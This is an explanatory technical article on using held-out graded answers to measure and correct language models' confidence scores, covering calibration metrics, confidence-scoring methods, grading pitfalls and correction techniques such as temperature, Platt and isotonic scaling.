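# Using held-out calibration data to tune how language models handle uncertainty

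## Confidence, accuracy and held-out data

A large language model can answer almost any question, but some of its answers are wrong, and these usually read much like the right ones. Developers who build products on such models therefore often want a rule for which answers the system gives, which it flags as doubtful and which it withholds, for instance by passing the question to a person. Most of these rules use a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Developers can compute the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer, or they can ask the model to write a figure such as "80%", which researchers call verbalized confidence.

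Answers with a confidence score of 0.9 may be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, and the developer has to grade them to find out. To do this, the developer collects questions like those users will ask, runs the model on them, and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer keeps this whole collection, called the calibration set, out of the model's training. It may hold a few dozen answers or a few thousand.

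Questions from the training data are a poor substitute for held-out questions because the model may have memorized the answers, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. A developer who picks the rule that looks best on the calibration set has picked it partly by luck, so measuring the rule's performance fairly requires a separate test set of graded answers that played no part in any choice.

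### What happens when every answer goes out

Without a rule, readers must sort the answers themselves, with little to go on except tone. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to add phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". When OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. For two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the shares were 39% and 49%, and those models were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they hedged.

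In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw the opening words of an answer to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied heavily on strongly worded answers in every language. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain answers, which models write by default, so leaving out the strong wording does not solve the problem.

A rule that withholds answers will also withhold some that would have been right. Once the answers are graded, a developer can count how many errors the rule stops and how many correct answers it withholds.

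### Two hundred graded answers

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has graded 200 answers, each with a verbalized confidence. The answers fall into four groups according to that confidence.

| Mean stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share right | Coverage if the system answers this group and all above it | Selective error rate at that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 80 | 8 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
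| 0.90 | 60 | 15 | 75% | 70% | 16.4% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 18 | 55% | 90% | 22.8% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 35% | 100% | 27% |

The model is right on 146 of the 200 questions, an accuracy of 73%, while its mean stated confidence is 87.8%.

The last two columns show what the system would do at different thresholds. A threshold is the confidence score below which the system withholds or flags an answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective error rate, which many papers call selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the developer places the threshold between the second and third groups, the system answers 140 questions and gets 23 of them wrong, which is 16.4%. The 60 answers it withholds include 31 errors and 29 correct answers, so it loses almost one correct answer for each error it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error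 harms the people who use the system.

The grades also show how misleading the raw scores are. The 140 answers above that cut have a mean stated confidence of 94%, so a developer who took the scores literally would have expected 6% of them to be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The invented model fails this in all four groups. The usual summary of the failure is the expected calibration error (ECE): sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here the gaps are 7, 15, 25 and 25 points, and the sum runs as follows:

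(80 × 0.07 + 60 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.148, or 14.8 points.

That equals the difference between 87.8% and 73%, but only because the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group. If a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, the overall difference can be near zero while the ECE is large. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and that researchers seldom justify their choice.

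Discrimination is a separate property: how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical scale. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The invented model has an AUROC of 0.74 if each answer has its group's mean score.

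A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating correct answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. If a model is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can help because any threshold accepts either all of its answers, with a 70% error rate, or none. Another model might be right half the time and give every correct answer a score of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. It is very overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.97 removes every error.

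Something close to the first case occurs in practice. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of math questions and could solve 81.8% of the full set, counting a question as solved if any of five tries succeeded. The two percentages nearly match, but only 79.0% of the model's individual decisions were right, slightly below the 81.8% it would have reached by attempting every question.

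Two further measures each reflect more than one property. The first, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it, so it works well as an overall grade but doesn't show which of the two is the problem. If we use the group means as confidence scores, the invented model's Brier score is 0.192. A model with the same accuracy that stated 73% for every answer would get 0.197, even though its confidence scores could not rank its answers at all. The results are close because the invented model's overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of its ranking.

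The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average selective error rate across all levels of coverage, from only the most confident answers to all of them. Lower is again better. For the 200 answers, it is about 0.15 if ties within a group are ordered randomly, compared with 0.27 for a score that ranks answers at random. A more accurate model gets a smaller area even when its ranking is no better, so a difference in area between models of different accuracy may not reflect a difference in ranking.

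Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores whether confidence scores match how often the answers are correct. That view is fair when a person reads the score and acts on it. It is less convincing when a system withholds answers that score below a threshold, because a threshold separates answers only by the order of their scores, so poor ranking limits what any threshold can achieve.

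### How overconfident current models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time.

The models' calibration depended strongly on question difficulty, which the average does not show. One of the six question sets gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then asked for a guess at their age at death and the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The correct probability can be calculated from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Lowering stated confidence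 uniformly would therefore have improved calibration on the hard questions and worsened it on the easy ones.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did far better on this task than ordinary chat models, with a mean ECE of 3.7 points against 15.0. The task may make them look better calibrated than they are, because the margin in the question shows how hard it is, and most factual questions have no such cue. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training.

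Part of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after this stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the probabilities that the models gave to the four answer options. After post-training, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but the ECE rose from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 when the models also received the questions in the chat format that the public uses. The total increase in ECE ranged from about 5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 36 for the smallest Gemma 3.

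The same experiments showed what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call an ownership bias. On average, the model was 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the method of asking, when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

Incentives in testing have the same effect. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who credit this point to Kalai and colleagues, add that developers rarely measure the resulting calibration. They searched the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They describe the search as illustrative, however, and may have missed some.

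For the newest models, public evidence consists mainly of counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Many of these counts come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. Unlike plain accuracy, this score penalizes wrong guesses. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best of the models it first evaluated scored 4.8, which means that model gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

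Progress since then has been fast. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions correct. This version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. The difference between the two scores implies that the model answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. If partial answers count as abstentions, its coverage was roughly 91% and its selective error rate roughly 13%.

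Much of the gain reflects wider knowledge, and the models' restraint in answering has not always improved as much. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a similar split in the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy and fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 records a net score of 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1, on the benchmark's public questions. Mythos 5 scored the same within the margin of error, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

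Low error counts need the same scrutiny. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A system that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little unless coverage is reported with it.

Each of these results describes a single threshold for choosing between answering and abstaining, the one that the model's training happened to produce. A hospital and a trivia app would need different thresholds.

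### Three uses of the grades

The developer can use the 200 graded answers to correct the scores that users see, lowering the score for answers in the top group from 0.97 to 0.90 and in the bottom group from 0.60 to 0.35. The order of the groups stays the same, so the coverage and selective error rate at each cutoff in the table do not change.

Developers can also use the grades to set a threshold for answering. A developer willing to accept 17% errors could have the model answer only questions in the top two groups, where the observed error rate was 16.4%. That rate comes from 140 answers, a small enough sample that the true rate may well be higher, and a careful choice of threshold allows for that.

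The developer can also train the model on the grades so that it abstains more often where it tends to fail. Of the three methods, only training changes the model itself. It can improve the ranking of answers as well as their confidence scores, but it can damage the model's ability to answer. Grades used in training no longer count as held out, so the developer has to grade new answers from the retrained model before correcting its scores or setting its threshold.

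## Choosing a confidence score and grading a calibration set

A developer needs a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones reasonably well before correcting stated confidence or setting a threshold, because neither step normally improves the ranking. Six scores cover most current practice, and they differ mainly in what access to the model they require and how many calls they take.

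### How each score works

Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output. The developer can request it together with the answer or in a second prompt afterwards. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) uses a single prompt to request an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second prompt, which repeats the question and the model's full response, to request a number from 0 to 100.

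Answer-token probability is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer, which are words or pieces of words. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Long answers get low products because they have more factors, so developers often take the root that matches the number of tokens, here the cube root, which gives 0.88. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that even on multiple-choice questions, someone has to decide which tokens count as the answer.

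To compute P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True" or "Yes" as the score. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 would give a score of 0.75. Capitals and leading spaces can produce different tokens for the same word, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants. Some studies also use the name P(True) for a number that the model writes in a second call, which is a form of verbalized confidence.

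Agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency, requires asking the same question several times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. The score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Voss computes it as

1 − H / log₂ N, where H = −Σ p log₂ p,

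N is the number of samples and p is the share of samples in each group. If five samples split three to two, agreement is 0.6 and this score is 0.58. If they split three, one and one, agreement is still 0.6, but the score falls to 0.41 because the samples that disagree with the majority also disagree with each other.

Comparing samples can take more compute than generating them. Voss matched short answers as text. For longer answers, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used the model itself to judge whether two responses match. Comparing every pair among ten samples takes 45 comparisons, but comparing only the answer the user will see with the others takes nine.

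A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on graded answers. Its input is a hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at one of its layers as it processes the text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that in three small open models, the pattern in the hidden states that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the pattern that predicts stated confidence. A probe may therefore pick up information that the model's stated confidence lacks.

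| Score | Access needed | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 1, or 2 if asked after the answer |
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | 1 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Often 5 to 10, plus any comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Often 5 to 10, plus any comparisons |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's internal activations | 1, after training |

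The choice of confidence score often depends on what the developer can access. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could get token probabilities from only two of the nine models they tested. Hidden states are generally available only for models that the developer runs directly.

### Which score ranks answers best

Which confidence score works best depends on the task. Voss compared scores on 836 hard questions about tables of data, which the models mostly got wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used 99 trivia questions, which two newer models mostly got right. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

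| Score | Llama 3.3 70B, tables | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tables | GPT-4o mini, tables | DeepSeek Flash, trivia | Claude Sonnet 5, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, given with the answer | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Self-rating in a second call | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |

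Agreement beat verbalized confidence for all three models on tables but did worse for both models on trivia. This is probably because errors in reading or adding up a table vary between samples, while a false belief produces the same wrong answer each time. In the trivia study, all three extra samples repeated the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The trivia figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra samples, while Voss drew five in total.

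Sampling several answers to measure agreement can also improve accuracy, which AUROC does not show, because the majority answer is often better than a single one. In Voss's study, sampling raised Llama's accuracy from 33.0% to 42.5%. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) reports a larger gain for a small Qwen model on grade-school math, from 76% to 93% with five samples. Since the majority answer can differ from the single one, the AUROCs for agreement and for verbalized confidence describe somewhat different sets of answers.

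Where token probabilities are available, they can provide a good confidence score with little computation. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A score computed from the first token of a single answer had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning among several samples and 0.70 for verbalized confidence.

On the medical exam questions that Mishra and colleagues used, probes beat agreement among samples by 6 to 11 points of AUROC for four small models. But on the two larger ones, P(True) came within a point of the probe without any training. The models were judging answers that the researchers supplied, so the result may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

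The ranking of confidence scores can also depend on the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 compared with 0.21 for verbalized confidence, but verbalized confidence had the lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.30 compared with 0.44. These differences were within the margin of error, and no score was reliable enough to be the only basis for abstaining.

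ECE is a poor guide for choosing a confidence score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three scores on 842 questions, of which small Qwen models answered 28% correctly. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of about 3 points, compared with about 7 for agreement, because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. But it separated right answers from wrong ones much less well, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 compared with 0.147). A developer can correct poor calibration afterwards, so it makes sense to choose the score by its AUROC or risk-coverage curve, measured on graded answers from the product's own task.

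### What a coarse score rules out

A score can rank answers well and still take so few values that the developer has hardly any thresholds to choose from. Suppose the model in the example of 200 graded answers wrote only four different confidences, one for each group, leaving the developer with four possible thresholds. If the target is a selective error rate of 15%, only the strictest threshold meets it, and the system answers 40% of questions. A finer score would let it answer part of the second group as well. Even choosing 40 of the 60 answers in that group at random would bring coverage to 60% with an error rate of 15% on average.

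In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in a system that flags phishing and spam. The score is the model's estimate of how likely an email is to be malicious or unwanted, and the target was to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores across the whole collection, and GPT-4o gave 10.

The researchers first tried two standard corrections. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single fitted number, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to observed rates. Neither can reverse the order of two scores or separate two emails with the same score. With 11 score values, Claude's cutoff fell in the same gap between values each time, so neither correction changed any decision. The system flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, four times the target, and caught 93.8% of the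 unwanted ones (its recall).

They then set a stricter cutoff using 2,000 other legitimate emails, flagging a new email only if at most 19 of these scored as high or higher. This conformal rule keeps the expected false alarm rate at or below 1%, as long as later legitimate emails come from the same mix. For Claude, false alarms fell to 0.8% and recall to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Its scores took only ten values, and no cutoff gave a false alarm rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so staying under 1% meant using the 0.1% cutoff. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this job.

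Averaging three randomly sampled scores for each email gave GPT-4o 105 different values and raised its recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. A single random draw produced 33 values but a recall of only 28.5%, so extra values help only when they carry information. Splitting ties at random raised recall to 80.0% but left about one email in six to chance.

Newer models still give coarse confidence scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Since all of those answers have the same score, a threshold can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

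When Sun and colleagues asked for scores with three decimal places, ranking got worse all six times they tried it. They had more success asking the model ten reworded or more specific questions about each case and combining the answers with a logistic regression. The version with specific questions raised the median number of usable levels from 6 to 228, but it ranked cases better than a single verbalized score in only 4 of 25 comparisons and took ten calls per case. Agreement is also coarse, since five samples allow only five values, or seven with semantic entropy.

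Before grading hundreds of answers, a developer should therefore count the distinct confidence scores and the share of answers at each, which requires no grades. If most answers have the same score, a different method of scoring confidence is likely to help more than any correction to the existing scores.

### Collecting the questions

The calibration set should be a random draw from the questions that users actually ask. Convenient sources are often skewed. Answers that users complained about contain too many errors, and questions that staff invented tend to be cleaner than real ones. Bista and colleagues describe the same problem with emails, which are confirmed as legitimate when a filter clears them, an analyst reviews them or a customer vouches for them. Each route favors certain kinds of email. They suggest keeping the main types in the same proportions as in later use. A product without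 users has to start with questions from a pilot and replace them once real ones arrive.

Before generating the answers, the developer should fix the model version, the prompt, any documents supplied with it, and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. The developer should also fix the confidence prompt, because a threshold fitted to one prompt may be wrong for another. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent wordings of the confidence prompt for the same answers, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and confidence in five verbal categories.

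With a commercial model, developers can't control some of this. The version of Claude Sonnet 5 that Meyer and colleagues used did not accept a temperature setting, and a provider's update can change both the answers and their confidence. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new system, collecting fresh examples and calibrating again after any such change.

If near-duplicates of a question land in both the calibration set and the test set, the test looks easier than real use. If they all land in the calibration set, 200 answers may provide only as much evidence as 50. Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical text, then found 16 more that matched once they stripped out minor formatting differences. Mishra and colleagues had several rewrites of each medical fact and kept them on the same side of every split. Keeping repeats together is better than deleting them when users often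 ask the same thing, because deletion would change the mix of questions.

### Grading the answers

Exact match, which compares an answer with a list of accepted ones, is easy to run and works best for short answers. Code and math have other automatic checks, such as running unit tests or comparing the final number. These methods often mark correct answers wrong because of their form. Using exact match, Meyer and colleagues measured accuracies of 86% and 88% for their two models. After they reread every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, the figures rose to 91% and 92%. One answer had been marked wrong for giving "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell", and in another case the reference answer was wrong. Since they reread only the answers marked wrong, any wrong answers that exact match had accepted still counted as correct.

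Grading mistakes matter more in calibration than in ordinary testing. If the grader marks a correct, high-confidence answer wrong, the model looks overconfident, and the developer may lower the scores or raise the threshold to fix a fault the model doesn't have.

Human graders can recognize a paraphrase and look up a disputed fact, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Having two people grade part of the set independently shows where the grading rules are unclear. Graders should not see the confidence score because it could sway them.

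A model judge is faster and can grade long answers, but its grades need checking. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. The model labeled 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the error rate. In the running example, 23 of the 140 answers above the threshold are wrong, or 16.4%. A judge that passes 5% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes would find about 21.9 errors, or 15.6%. If the judge also fails 5% of right answers, it adds about 5.9 false errors, and the measured rate becomes 19.8%. In general,

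measured error rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b,

where e is the true error rate, a is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and b is the share of right answers that it fails. If a and b are known, the developer can recover the true rate as (measured rate − b) / (1 − a − b), which here is (0.198 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 16.4%.

When errors are rare, most of the judge's mistakes are of the second kind. With a true error rate of 2%, the rate measured with this judge would be 6.8%, and no threshold would appear to meet a 2% target.

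The formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all answers. A judge that shares the model's misconceptions will tend to mark its confident errors as correct, and those errors matter most. Suppose the judge marks only 3 of the 54 wrong answers in the full set as correct, but all three are in the top group. That group then appears to have 5 errors in 80 answers, or 6.3%, when the true figure is 10%.

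People should therefore regrade a random sample of both passes and failures, mostly from answers above the likely threshold. With 200 answers, using a judge this way saves little work. Five percent of 23 wrong answers is about one, too few to estimate how often the judge passes errors, so having people grade the whole set is simpler. A judge becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of answers and people can check several hundred.

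### Dividing the data into roles

Some graded answers are for building the score, for example by training a probe, weighting several signals or choosing among confidence prompts. Others are for fitting the correction or the threshold, and the rest are for testing the finished system. No answer should be used for more than one of these purposes. A probe fits the answers it was trained on better than new ones, so a threshold set on those answers would let through more errors than expected.

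Sun and colleagues kept 30% of their data for testing and split the rest three to one between fitting the regression and fitting the correction. From 1,000 questions, that makes 525 for the regression, 175 for the correction and 300 for testing. Ghosh and colleagues divided each group of 500 questions into 300, 100 and 100.

Verbalized confidence needs no training, so the developer in the example can use all 200 answers to fit a correction or a threshold, then grade new answers for the test. But if the developer tries five confidence prompts and keeps the one with the best AUROC, they also need a separate set of graded answers for choosing the prompt.

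Published studies don't always keep these roles separate. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on every second layer of each model and reported the layer that did best on the test questions, though they found many layers did about equally well. Sun and colleagues used the test set to choose the threshold for their coverage figures, which they describe as an upper bound.

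## Correcting stated confidence with a calibration set

A correction is a function that takes the model's stated confidence and returns a number closer to the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The developer fits it once to the calibration set and then applies it to the stated confidence of every later answer. The model and its answers stay the same. The four corrections in common use differ mainly in how many numbers they estimate from the grades, which affects how many grades they need.

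### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on log-odds. The function logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) turns a confidence of 0.50 into 0, 0.90 into 2.20 and 0.97 into 3.48. Its inverse, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling estimates one number, the temperature T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T).

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes it away from 50%. The developer usually picks the T with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(corrected confidence) over right answers and −ln(1 − corrected confidence) over wrong ones. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, which makes the best T easy to compute.

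Suppose every answer in the running example has its group's mean stated confidence. The best temperature is then 1.89, which lowers 0.97 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.76. But it lowers 0.60 only to 0.55, although only 35% of those answers were right. No temperature can bring that group much closer to 35%, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%.

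This limit matters most for weak models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 50 points minus its accuracy. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set came within about a point of that limit. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, so its limit was 27.6 points. Its ECE was 28.3.

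Platt scaling avoids the problem by estimating two numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

For the 200 answers, the best fit is a = 0.94 and b = −1.03. A stated confidence of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, which the fit changes to −0.65, a probability of 0.34. The corrected confidences for the other three groups are 0.90, 0.74 and 0.57.

Both fits can fail when a small calibration set contains no errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, 12% of samples of 20 answers will contain no errors. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which turns every confidence above 50% into 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the grades slightly.

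Platt's original method smooths the grades (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005, *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*). With R right answers and W wrong ones, it replaces the grade of 1 for a right answer with (R + 1) / (R + 2) and the grade of 0 for a wrong answer with 1 / (W + 2). Twenty right answers and no wrong ones would then give a corrected confidence of 21/22, or about 95%.

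### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the range of confidence scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of answers in its bin that are correct. Developers usually make the bins equally wide or put the same number of answers in each.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the grades in squared error. The number of steps depends on the data. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, works as follows:

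1. Sort the answers by stated confidence and put those with the same confidence in one block.
2. Give each block its share of right answers.
3. Where a block's share is no higher than that of the block below it, merge the two and use the share for the merged block.
4. Repeat until the shares rise from each block to the next.

In the running example, the share of correct answers already rises with stated confidence, from 35% to 55%, 75% and 90%. Isotonic regression therefore pools no groups and changes 0.60 to 0.35, 0.80 to 0.55, 0.90 to 0.75 and 0.97 to 0.90. Histogram binning with one bin per group gives the same result.

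The two methods differ when neighboring groups are out of order. Suppose the 60 answers in the 0.90 group had two different confidences.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 40 | 29 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 0.86 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The less confident answers were right more often, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both a confidence of 45/60, or 0.75. That lies between the neighboring values of 0.55 and 0.90, so the pooling stops. Histogram binning with a separate bin for each group would reverse their order, although a difference of 7.5 points could easily be chance with so few answers.

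Both methods can also produce a corrected confidence of 100% if every answer in a block is right. *Pinocchio* (2026) prevents this by limiting the output of isotonic regression to between 1% and 99%.

The next table compares the corrections on the original four groups.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression or histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
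| 0.97 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 35% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| ECE on these 200 answers | 14.8 points before correction | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The zero in the last column appears because both methods copy the observed shares, so it isn't evidence that they work. Measuring how well any of these corrections works requires a test set.

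### Choosing a correction for a small set

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases for nine kinds of classifier. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression on sets smaller than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did at least as well on sets of 1,000 or more. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, also puts the changeover at about 1,000 cases.

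Many of those classifiers produced finely graded scores, which let isotonic regression fit many steps and overfit. Verbalized confidence usually takes far fewer values. Shen fitted corrections to 200 answers for each combination of model and question set. On new questions, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of 22 cases, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 7, and the two tied in 3.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared all four corrections on larger sets, fitting them to half of the answers and testing them on the other half. The table below gives the ECE in points for two of its comparisons, both with Llama 3.2 3B, and for two of Shen's.

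| Model and questions | Before | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 56.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 17.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC-Challenge | 68.7 | 26.2 | 3.0 | not tested | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | not tested | 2.8 |

Temperature scaling did well on MMLU but left large errors where the model got most questions wrong. Every correction made calibration slightly worse for Qwen2.5 14B, which was already well calibrated. The histogram result on MMLU is hard to explain, because with thousands of answers to fit, the share of right answers in each bin should be close to the true rate. How the researchers set up the method may be partly responsible.

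Other comparisons favor different methods. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on math questions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularized temperature scaling, found that method best or nearly best for most image classifiers. For one classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0.

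Platt scaling is a sensible first choice with a few hundred graded answers. It can lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, and it normally gives different scores different corrected values. With only a few dozen answers, temperature scaling is more stable, provided that even the least confident answers are right more than half the time. Isotonic regression is worth considering with more than about 1,000 answers, or when the model uses only a few confidence values and the calibration set has many answers at each one.

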